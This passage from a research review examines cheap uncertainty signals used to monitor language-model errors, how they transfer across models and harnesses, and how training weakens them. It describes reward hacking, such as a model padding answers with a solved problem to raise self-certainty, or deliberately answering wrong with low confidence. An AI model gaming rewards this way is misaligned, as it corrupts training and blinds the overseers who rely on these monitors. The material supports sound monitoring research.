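Althoubi also tested whether several signals together would transfer better than one. A linear classifier fitted on MATH-500 combined six signals: agreement, length, answer-token entropy, log-probability, the hedge count and a probe. It beat agreement alone by an average of 0.012 AUROC across all five benchmarks, but this gain came from MATH-500 itself. On the four benchmarks not used for fitting, the average difference was −0.0003, and the combination did worse than agreement in five of the eight models.

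The baseline in that test, agreement, already needs eight samples, and it had the largest weight in every fitted classifier. The test therefore doesn't show whether combining only the signals that need almost no extra compute would beat length alone on a new benchmark, the choice facing an operator who can't use repeated sampling.

The signals transfer better between similar tasks. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to predict uncertainty. Trained on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the model had an AUROC of 0.715 on questions about news articles, compared with 0.717 when trained on the news questions themselves. AUROC fell more in transfers to or from a set of clinical records. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds chosen on one benchmark kept the error rate broadly on target on another,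 but the shift was mild because both benchmarks test factual long-form writing.

### A new model

Althoubi fitted the six-signal classifier on one model family and tested it on another, again fitting on MATH-500 and testing on the other four benchmarks. The classifier estimates the probability that an answer is right, so the test measures ranking and calibration separately.

| Fitted on | Used on | AUROC | Calibration error |
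|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 | Olmo-3 | 0.870 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3 | Olmo-3 | 0.864 | 0.097 |
| Gemma-3 | Olmo-3 | 0.837 | 0.343 |
| Qwen3 | Qwen3 | 0.843 | 0.099 |
| Olmo-3 | Qwen3 | 0.843 | 0.152 |
| Gemma-3 | Qwen3 | 0.728 | 0.142 |
| Gemma-3 | Gemma-3 | 0.819 | 0.148 |
| Olmo-3 | Gemma-3 | 0.813 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3 | Gemma-3 | 0.806 | 0.189 |

The classifiers' ranking performance mostly carried over to other model families. In five of the six transfers, the classifier fitted on a different family came within 0.033 AUROC of the one fitted on the target family. Calibration carried over much less reliably. The Gemma-3 classifier ranked Olmo-3's answers nearly as well as the Olmo-3 classifier did, but its calibration error was 3.5 times as large. The Qwen3 classifier, though, was as well calibrated on Olmo-3 as the Olmo-3 classifier. An operator needs labelled answers from the new model to know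 whether a transferred classifier is well calibrated on it.

The classifier depends mostly on agreement, so its good ranking results are mainly evidence that agreement carries over, and only weak evidence that length or entropy alone would carry over as well.

**A fixed threshold can fail on a new model even when the ranking holds up.** Suppose an operator accepts every answer predicted to have at least an 80% chance of being right, and on a new model every prediction is 30 points too low. An answer with a true chance of 95% now scores 65%, so the system defers it, although it still ranks above an answer with a true chance of 85%. If the predictions are 30 points too high instead, the system accepts answers that are right only half the time. AUROC is the same in both cases because the ranking doesn't change. Calibration error averages the size of the gaps without their direction, so an operator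 can't tell from a figure of 0.343 which of these mistakes to expect.

Differences in answer length are a likely reason that a rule fitted to one model can fail on another. On MATH-500, Gemma-3-12B averaged 859 tokens per answer and Olmo-3-Think-7B averaged 6,105. A rule fitted to Gemma's answer lengths will classify nearly every Olmo answer as extremely long.

### Switching reasoning on

The two Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison because each can be run with and without reasoning while its parameters stay the same. For Qwen3-8B, the classifier's weight on answer log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. Turning reasoning on therefore made a confident answer token count against the answer instead of for it. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes, and Althoubi claims a reversal only for the smaller model.

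The proposed explanation is that, after a long reasoning trace, the probability of the answer token measures how strongly the trace favors that answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right. This resembles the earlier reason for doubting first-token checks on reasoning models.

The reversal is less certain than it sounds. Each weight describes what log-probability adds once the other five signals, including agreement, are in the formula, so a signal that is mildly useful by itself can get a negative weight. Each weight also comes from a single fit without a margin of error, and Qwen3-8B made few mistakes with reasoning on, which left few examples of errors for the fit.

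The paper's main finding concerns agreement. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. If four of eight answers are wrong and three of those four are identical, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

$$\frac{3 \times 2}{4 \times 3} = 0.5.$$

Turning reasoning on raised this figure in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), by a median of 0.133. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Reasoning also makes the model right more often, so the two modes fail on different problems. But the increase remained in all nine comparisons that had enough problems on which both modes made at least two errors.

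Agreement is a less reliable warning of errors when wrong answers match. On the four new benchmarks, turning reasoning on lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.869 to 0.805 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.893 to 0.830 for Qwen3-32B, though not every benchmark showed this pattern. Reasoning gives the operator more correct answers but makes agreement a somewhat weaker monitor for the remaining errors.

### Do the signals improve decisions?

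A signal with a decent AUROC may still not improve any decision. Althoubi tested this with voting. In a plain majority vote, the system samples eight answers and returns the most common one. In a weighted vote, each answer counts in proportion to a confidence signal. Althoubi set the weights in seven ways (the six signals and the fitted classifier) across eight models and five benchmarks, for 280 combinations.

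None of the 280 beat the plain vote after a correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five reached the 5% significance level, while chance alone would produce about 14.

Weighting the votes gains little, mostly because it rarely changes the winning answer. If five samples give 12 and three give 15, the weighted vote picks 15 only when the average weight of the three is more than 5/3 that of the five. Weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The average gain was 0.15 percentage points on MATH-500 and 0.6 on AIME, neither distinguishable from zero.

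This is strong evidence against using the signals to reweight votes, at least with eight samples. It is less informative about monitoring, because a monitor that sends doubtful answers to a person only has to detect that something may be wrong, not identify the right alternative. Althoubi also did not test systems that discard low-confidence samples before the vote.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

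Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate below a limit set by the operator. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used it in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* to build CRC Monitor, which checks an output while the model is still generating it. After each step, the output gets a safety score from another model or from a statistic that takes little compute, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold $\lambda$.

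The threshold comes from a calibration set:

1. The operator collects outputs that resemble future traffic, labels them and keeps the safe ones. Suppose there are $n = 99$.
2. For each output, the operator records the lowest score of any step. The monitor would flag that output exactly when this lowest score is below $\lambda$.
3. The operator picks the highest acceptable false-positive rate $\epsilon$, for example 5%.
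4. For each possible threshold, the operator calculates $\hat R(\lambda)$, the share of the safe outputs that it would flag, and takes the largest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon.$$

If a threshold flags $k$ of the 99 safe outputs, the left side is $(k+1)/100$. This is at most 5% when $k$ is at most four, so the operator sets $\lambda$ to the fifth-lowest of the 99 recorded scores.

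Suppose one new safe output is added to the 99. If it comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The monitor flags it only if its score is among the five lowest, which has a 5/100 chance. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the model, the kind of score or how the scores are distributed.

The guarantee depends on every position being equally likely, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. If the new traffic has harder questions, even the correct solutions will probably contain shakier steps and get lower scores. A new safe output then falls among the five lowest more than 5% of the time, and the calculation doesn't show how much more. The guarantee would still hold if only the model's failure rate changed, because it concerns only safe outputs. But harder questions usually change the safe outputs too.

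Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the true rate for one particular set of 99 could easily be 3% or 7%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen probability, but it requires a lower threshold. Smaller limits also require more calibration data. For the 0.6% false-positive rate in the first section's example, the operator would need at least 166 safe outputs, and the threshold could not flag any of them.

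The method also doesn't guarantee how many bad outputs the monitor catches, which depends on the score. A random score would satisfy the 5% limit and catch only 5% of them. Schirmer and colleagues monitored Mistral-7B's solutions to MATH problems, 26% of which were correct, with a false-positive limit of about 30%. The monitor caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions when the score came from a separate model trained to judge steps of mathematical reasoning. When the score was the lowest token log-probability in each step, which takes almost no extra computation, the monitor caught about half, compared with 30% for a random alarm.

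According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary on deeplearning.ai, the version with the separate judge caught about 75% of the wrong solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5 at a 20% false-positive limit. Haiku got 90% of the problems right, so at those rates only about 29% of the alarms would be correct. On average, the monitor raised an alarm about 40% of the way through the reasoning, earlier than a more complex method that analyses the whole history of scores.

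### What happens to the guarantee under a shift

Schirmer and colleagues calibrated and evaluated the monitor on the same datasets. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) changed the mix of questions. It used a related guarantee, which limits the error rate among the answers a system accepts, and scored answers to multiple-choice questions by the log-probability of the chosen option. When the mix of question groups shifted moderately, the standard method exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials.

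Suppose, for example, that at some threshold 2% of accepted answers to easy questions are wrong, as are 16% of accepted answers to hard questions. If the accepted answers are split evenly between easy and hard questions, the overall error rate is 9%, which is within a 10% limit. If 80% of them are for hard questions, the overall rate rises to 13.2%, even though the error rate within each group is the same.

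Salem and colleagues therefore set separate thresholds for subject and difficulty groups. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this removed the violations for two of the three models, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points compared with a single threshold. The improvement depended on grouping by difficulty, because without it violations returned in about 11% of trials. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the same two models either declined every question or still exceeded the limit in some group. Separate thresholds help only with groups that the operator thought to include, and each group needs its own labelled answers.

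### Estimating accuracy over batches

An operator may not need to know which answers are wrong, only whether the model is doing worse on some part of the traffic. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, built a monitor for that purpose. It calculates token entropy from the 20 most probable tokens at each position and summarises each response with ten statistics, such as the mean, the maximum and several percentiles. A classifier trained on labelled responses turns these into a probability $\hat P(x)$ that response $x$ is right. The estimated accuracy for a batch $D$ of $|D|$ responses is the average:

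$$\hat A(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \hat P(x).$$

Averaging makes the task easier because the classifier can rank single answers poorly as long as its mistakes cancel out over the batch.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested nine open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten mathematics and science benchmarks. They trained the classifier on a pair of benchmarks and estimated accuracy on the other eight. One pair combined easy and very hard problems (GSM8K and OlympiadBench), and the other combined two sets of medium difficulty (MATH and SciBench). The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The last column shows the rank correlation between the two after training on the easy and hard pair.

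| Model | Error, easy + hard | Error, medium | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 6 | 11 | 0.96 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 7 | 12 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 11 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 11 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 12 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 14 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 17 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 16 | 0.90 |

The monitor ranked unfamiliar benchmarks by accuracy in nearly the right order for most models. Its accuracy estimates were rougher, with an average error of 8 points, so a benchmark with 70% accuracy might come out at 62% or 78%. That is good enough to decide where to collect labels first, but not to certify that a model meets a target.

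The choice of training data mattered more than the design of the classifier. With only one training benchmark, the median error was between 20 and 27 points, depending on the model. With four, it was between 6 and 16. The worst training sets contained only hard problems, so the classifier had few examples of confident correct answers. GPQA plus a hard mathematics set gave a median error of 26 points, while GSM8K plus OlympiadBench gave 9.

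Some models still had large errors when the monitor was trained on nine benchmarks and tested on the tenth. The median error was 18 points for Qwen3-8B and 20 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 8 for Qwen3-4B. The ranking for gpt-oss-20b was still excellent (0.96), so its estimates seem to have been off by a fairly constant amount. The limit of 2,048 tokens per response may have hurt reasoning models most. An operator can't assume that a monitor that works on one model will also work on a larger model in the same family.

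Length may explain part of the success. A classifier that used only the total entropy of a response, which grows with every token, had a median error of 10 points, compared with 17 for one that used the mean entropy. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro did not include a baseline that counts tokens, so it is unclear how much entropy adds beyond length. The ten statistics in the main version don't include a total, which suggests that length doesn't explain all of the success, although one of them, the maximum, also tends to rise with length.

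They warn that a change in the prompt, such as a request for shorter solutions, can shift entropy without any change in the model's ability. If estimated accuracy drops after a team edits its prompt, the team should label some answers as right or wrong before concluding that the model has become less accurate.

### A new harness

An agent's harness affects the signals even if the model and the tasks stay the same. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, compared three open-source harnesses, OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode, with a "direct" condition in which the model gives one response without tools. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond:

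| Condition | Accuracy | Mean length of wrong runs relative to correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80.3% | 2.2 times |
| ZeroClaw | 77.8% | 1.1 times |
| OpenCode | 73.2% | 3.3 times |
| OpenClaw | 66.2% | 11.9 times |

Wrong runs were far longer than correct ones in OpenClaw and about the same length in ZeroClaw. A length alarm could therefore lose most of its value if an operator switched from OpenClaw to ZeroClaw, even with the same model. The exact ratios may be unreliable because they compare averages, which a few very long runs can dominate, and because some token counts are missing for all three harnesses.

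How a harness ends a failing run may account for some of the difference. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to label the errors in three models' incorrect runs on HLE-Verifiable, a set of very hard questions. Repetitive cycles appeared in 36.8% of the OpenCode runs and 39.4% of the ZeroClaw runs, but 13.0% of the OpenCode runs exhausted a budget, compared with none of the ZeroClaw runs. Similar model behaviour can therefore produce very different token counts.

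Entropy can also be misleading in agents. Zhou and colleagues found that entropy in Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B often fell after a tool returned a result, whether the run ended with a right or wrong answer. This is probably because a tool's output makes the next words easy to predict. If an agent runs the wrong calculation and gets 42, it can then report 42 with low entropy. Long incorrect runs with low average entropy also appeared in the direct condition and in OpenCode, so tools are not the only cause of low entropy in incorrect runs.

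A mean-entropy threshold set without tools could be too high once a harness adds them, because every tool result lowers the average. The monitor's precision would also change, since Qwen3.5-27B made more errors on GPQA-Diamond in every harness than without one.

The choice of uncertainty method seems to carry over to new tasks better than the threshold does. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. With the model held fixed, the rankings of uncertainty methods on different datasets had an average correlation of 0.79. An operator who moves an agent to new tasks can reasonably start with the method that worked before and set a new threshold using labelled runs from those tasks.

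## What does training do to the signals?

Training can make a surface feature a weaker or stronger warning sign, or leave it unchanged. The effect depends largely on whether the training treats right and wrong answers differently. Penalising all hedges removes most of what a hedge monitor detects, while rewarding high stated confidence only on right answers makes stated confidence more useful. Rewarding confidence regardless of correctness often improves a model for a while and then ruins its answers.

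Several experiments follow token probabilities or stated confidence through training. But no published study seems to have tested a length or hedging monitor on the same model before and after training with a penalty on that feature, so conclusions about how such penalties affect these monitors rest on inference.

### Entropy collapse

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer and rewards the model if it is correct. Entropy usually drops steeply during this training, even though the reward doesn't depend on it, as the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each position. Researchers call this entropy collapse.

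In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems affected log-probability as a sign of correctness. Before training, correct answers generally had a higher average log-probability than wrong ones. Afterwards, both averages were higher and the gap between them was narrower, though Jin and colleagues do not report that it vanished.

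Adding a training term that pushed entropy down made the model more overconfident than plain GRPO did. Pushing entropy up made it less overconfident, and a stronger push helped more. This is better evidence than the before-and-after comparison because the rest of the training stayed the same, but it comes from one model trained only on mathematics.

Training could shift the scores so that a monitor's old threshold no longer works. Suppose right answers have an average log-probability of −0.3 before training and wrong ones −0.5, and training raises these to −0.2 and −0.3. A threshold of −0.4 would flag the typical wrong answer before training but miss it afterwards. The monitor may also get worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, though a narrower gap between the averages doesn't guarantee this. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2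 before and after training, AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.64, but if the standard deviation halves along with the gap, AUROC stays at 0.76. Jin and colleagues plotted the distributions but did not calculate AUROC, so a new threshold might recover some of the lost performance.

Training can improve a model's answers without collapsing its entropy. When Jin and colleagues adjusted the entropy term during training to keep entropy near its starting level, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more than it did without the term. Entropy also depended on how varied the training problems were and on settings such as how far a single update may raise a token's probability. Two models built from the same base can therefore need different entropy thresholds, and a customer of a closed model usually won't know which settings the provider used.

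Training also seems to make stated confidence less reliable. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), even well-calibrated models tend to become overconfident after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to rewards that depend only on correctness, which penalize a wrong guess no more than an admission of doubt.

### More hedging, less information

Reasoning training has the opposite effect on the wording of traces, making them express doubt more often. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same families, using six benchmarks and 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which also take images. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 traces for nine behaviours, including whether the trace expressed doubt, ambiguity or confusion.

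Reasoning models expressed doubt in 25% to 85% of their traces, three to seven times the rate of the other models, which did so in 4% to 28%. Yet doubt was a weak sign of error. When a trace expressed doubt, accuracy was 13.9 percentage points lower in the text-only models and 16.1 points lower in the models that take images.

Much of even that difference may come from hard questions. To control for difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems from the reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, then compared traces of the same problem with and without each behaviour:

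| Behaviour in the trace | Change in accuracy, reasoning version | Change in accuracy, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses doubt | +0.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Corrects an earlier step | +26.7 points | +7.8 points |

In the instruction-tuned version, doubt was a mild warning about the particular attempt. In the reasoning version, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

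This seems to conflict with Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who found more hedges in wrong answers than in right ones to the same question. But Nyandwi and colleagues recorded only whether a trace expressed any doubt, while Wang, Zhu and colleagues counted hedges relative to length. If nearly every trace contains a "maybe", its presence is not very informative, but the number of hedges may still be. More hedging also leaves fewer traces without any hedge, the group in which *SELFDOUBT* found 96.1% accuracy.

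A word list that counts both hedges and phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" as doubt could also cancel out part of the signal, because in the table a trace containing a self-correction is more likely to be right than another attempt at the same problem. The size of this effect is uncertain because GPT-4o had the correct answer while labelling, and may have been more likely to label a revision as a correction when the trace's answer was right.

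The same flaw probably inflates the study's most striking result. Text-only traces whose confidence was judged to match the strength of their reasoning were right 99.6% of the time, while the rest were right only 20.0% of the time. A judge who already knows that an answer is wrong is unlikely to call its confidence justified, and a runtime monitor would not know whether the answer is wrong.

The study compares finished models and does not follow one model through training. The increase in hedging is well established, but its exact cause is uncertain because the paired versions may differ in ways other than their training.

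### A null result on sycophancy

Rewarding a model for agreeing with its users might also make its confidence less reliable. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B for 750 steps. The reward was +1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt and −1 for contradicting it, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for language that sounded certain. A control version learned from correct trivia answers instead.

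Sahoo then gave all the versions 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. Calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the version trained to agree. The difference between the first and last figures is not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so this test does not show the collapse described in the paper's title.

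The result doesn't show that sycophancy training is harmless. The margins of error are about 0.05 wide, so the test could have missed a moderate change. The training may also have been too weak, since the original model corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts. Sahoo measured calibration but not AUROC, which matters more for a monitor that only has to rank answers.

Sahoo also corrected each model's probabilities with a formula fitted on 200 of the questions. This reduced the calibration error to 0.042 for the sycophantic version, 0.037 for the control and 0.060 for the original. Sahoo interprets the 0.005 gap between the two trained versions as lasting damage, but it is small enough to be noise. The sycophantic version was also better calibrated than the original after the correction.

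### Who penalises hedges?

Developers often train language models with a separate reward model, which learns from human preferences to score answers. The language model then shifts towards answers that score well. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models treat hedges by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five gave higher scores to wrong answers without the hedge than to wrong answers with it. When the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

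Older studies found similar preferences. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models trained on human feedback used more expressions of certainty than hedges, while base models and models trained only to follow instructions did the reverse. This comparison is the closest thing to a before-and-after count of hedges, but it does not measure how well the hedges predicted errors. The study's reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and emphatic ones 0.82. Human raters disliked hedges but did not favour emphatic language. These preferences therefore push models towards plain statements, which contain no hedges for a monitor to detect.

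Language models that grade answers show the same bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had a Llama 3 model compare answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5. The judge favoured GPT-4o 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% when GPT-4o's answers contained phrases expressing a level of confidence.

Benchmarks can also discourage models from declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that when a grader gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, declining never maximises the expected score. On a four-option question, a blind guess scores 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that four of the most widely used benchmarks give no credit for declining. Developers who choose between versions of a model by these scores will tend to select the one that guesses. Such benchmarks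 don't discourage hedging if the grader reads only the chosen letter, because "I think it's B" then scores the same as "B".

Developers can also reverse this pressure. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Any monitor can detect an explicit "I don't know". The remaining errors may be harder to catch because the model is more likely to have been sure of them.

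### What a hedging penalty would do to a monitor

Suppose hedges appear in 60% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and a monitor flags every answer that contains a hedge. For a yes-or-no signal like this,

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{0.60 - 0.20}{2} = 0.70.$$

Now suppose further training penalises hedges and removes nine in ten of them, whether the answer is right or wrong. Hedges then appear in 6% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, and AUROC falls to 0.52. Accuracy stays the same because the answers themselves don't change. The table shows the effect on 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong.

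| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 120 of 200 | 12 of 200 |
| Right answers flagged | 160 of 800 | 16 of 800 |
| Precision | 43% | 43% |
| Wrong answers among those let through | 11% | 19% |

Precision doesn't change, because the penalty removes true and false alarms in the same proportion. An operator who only checks flagged answers would see the same share of real errors as before and a tenth as many alarms, and could mistake this for a better model. To notice the failure, the operator has to label a sample of the answers the monitor let through.

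A different reward could improve the same monitor. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model should prefer a plain right answer to a hedged one, but a hedged wrong answer to a plain one. If training removed nine in ten hedges from right answers and left wrong answers unchanged, the monitor would still catch 60% of errors, and its AUROC would rise to 0.79. Fein and colleagues removed the component of their reward models' internal activations that corresponds to hedging. The reward models then preferred plain answers on questions they had judged correctly and hedged answers on the others. No language model was trained with these reward models, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would hedge more informatively.

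### Length penalties

Length's ability to predict errors doesn't depend on one training recipe. It can predict errors in models without reasoning training, as Althoubi found, and in models trained with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by length. Training that deliberately targets length could still change the signal, and reward models can favor either longer or shorter answers. Fein and colleagues had a model rewrite correct solutions to school mathematics problems, which raised their average length from 171 words to 477. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was long, while several newer ones picked it less often, probably because their developers had overcorrected for a preference for long answers.

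The effect on a monitor would depend on which traces training shortens. Suppose right answers take about 2,000 tokens and wrong ones about 6,000, and the monitor flags any trace longer than 4,000.

- If a penalty halves every trace, the ranking and AUROC stay the same. But the typical wrong answer now has 3,000 tokens, so the monitor misses it until the operator lowers the threshold.
- If a strict limit squeezes all traces to about 2,000 tokens, length no longer separates right from wrong answers.
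- If the reward favours short traces only when the answer is right, the gap may grow and length may become a better signal.

*Correct, Concise and Complete* provides the closest evidence. After several kinds of training to shorten Qwen3-8B's traces, the model's wrong answers still tended to have longer traces than its correct ones. This is evidence against the length signal disappearing entirely, but it doesn't show how much of the signal survived.

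Discouraging certain phrases can also change output length. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) blocked phrases linked to confidence as models wrote, which made the reasoning traces considerably shorter. The models' confidence did not consistently change with length. The intervention took place during generation rather than training, but the result suggests that a model trained to hedge less may also need a new length threshold.

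### Rewarding the model's own confidence

Some researchers use a confidence signal as the reward itself, since it requires no correct answers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, call their version Intuitor. It rewards self-certainty, the baseline score in the tests by Grünefeld and colleagues, which rises as the token probabilities become less even. For an answer of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$ possible tokens,

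$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}\ln\bigl(|V|\,p_t(v)\bigr).$$

With only three possible tokens, probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 give a self-certainty of 0.07, while 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.93. Entropy can't fall below zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit. A model can keep raising self-certainty by making unlikely tokens even less likely, without changing what it writes.

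Intuitor limits this problem by using self-certainty only to compare answers:

1. The model writes seven answers to the same question.
2. The system calculates each answer's self-certainty and standardizes the scores within the group.
3. GRPO trains the model on these scores instead of on scores for correctness.

Qwen2.5-3B answered 54.4% of MATH-500 correctly before training, 61.2% after training on mathematics problems with Intuitor, and 63.6% after training with ordinary GRPO, which used correct answers. On a programming benchmark, the Intuitor model scored 15.3% and the GRPO model scored 8.5%.

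Zhao and colleagues also tried adjusting the model's parameters to raise self-certainty directly. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Unlike the relative version, this method can raise the score by sharpening the probabilities without favouring one answer over another.

The relative version could also be exploited when a frozen copy of the original model calculated the scores. After about 100 updates, the trained model had learned to raise its self-certainty by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the scorer was the current model, which changed along with the answers.

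Self-certainty remained useful as a monitor after a model was trained on it, at least in the short run. On MATH-500, self-certainty separated right from wrong answers better after Intuitor than after GRPO, although the model had become more confident overall. The test used the same kind of mathematics as the training, so it doesn't show whether the separation would carry over to other subjects.

### Do the gains last?

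Later work suggests that the gains are temporary. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards based on a small Qwen3 model's confidence or on agreement between its answers. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. It fell most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting, but even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Zhao and colleagues' longer comparisons lasted only two passes through 7,500 problems, which may be why Intuitor looked stable. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes another experiment in which rewards for low entropy and self-certainty at first worked as well as training with correct answers, but later left the model worse than at the start.

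Each reward can go up without better answers, and the way it does so usually determines how the training fails:

| Reward | Easy way to raise it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability of the answer | Write fewer tokens | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | Add predictable text | Very long answers |
| Low token entropy | Repeat likely tokens | Repetition, in one case of a single character |
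| Self-certainty from a frozen scorer | Add a solved problem | Longer answers and a collapse in accuracy |

Several of these failures would also mislead a monitor. An entropy monitor would rate the repetitive outputs as safe, as with the loops described earlier. Hedge monitors may also become less reliable. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), training for low entropy can make a model overconfident and cause it to leave out transition tokens, the words that link or redirect its reasoning.

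He and colleagues explain the rise and fall mathematically for majority voting, which rewards each answer that matches the most common one. Let $p$ be the model's probability of giving the majority answer, and let $\beta$ set how strongly training holds the model close to its previous version. If each round of training ran to its optimum, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

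With $\beta = 1$, a majority of 60% grows to 80% after one round and 92% after two. Real training moves in the same direction, but in smaller steps. The formula doesn't include correctness, so a wrong majority grows the same way as a right one.

He et al. rewarded a model for confidence on 25 problems, one at a time. The model's preferred answer switched from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only three. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. A confidence reward therefore works best where confidence already predicted correctness well.

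The formula also predicts that agreement would stop working as a monitor if training continued until every sample gave the majority answer. Suppose that, before training, an average of 90% of samples agree when the majority answer is right and 60% when it is wrong. After such training, both figures would be 100% and the AUROC of agreement would be 0.5. Drawing more samples wouldn't reveal the remaining errors, because every sample would give the same wrong answer.

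### Confidence reward hacking

Developers can avoid this by rewarding stated confidence only to the extent that it matches correctness. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a badly designed reward of this kind can teach a model to give a wrong answer deliberately and state very low confidence, because its confidence is then accurate. They call this confidence reward hacking.

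Their Brier-$k$ rewards show how it happens. For a stated confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, the model receives $1 - k(1-c)^2$ if it is right and $-kc^2$ if it is wrong. A larger $k$ gives calibration more weight relative to correctness. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is

$$p\bigl(1 - k(1-p)^2\bigr) - (1-p)\,kp^2 = p - kp(1-p).$$

If the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly and $k = 2$, an attempt that honestly reports 30% confidence scores 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12 on average. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence scores 0, so giving up is better. With $k = 1$, the honest attempt averages 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09, which is higher than the score for giving up.

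A reward that prevents this kind of hacking must meet three conditions:

- Higher confidence earns more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong.
- Stating the true probability of being right earns the highest expected reward.
- The expected reward for an honest statement rises as the model becomes more likely to be right.

Brier-1 meets all three conditions. Brier-2 fails the third, because its honest reward falls as $p$ rises from 0 to 0.25 and stays below zero until $p$ reaches 0.5. Log-1 gives $1 + \ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. It also fails the third condition, and it makes giving up worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

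Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward on two datasets. One was HotpotQA, from which they had removed some of the passages needed to answer the questions. The other, DeepMath, contains hard mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
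| Brier-1 | 63.2% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

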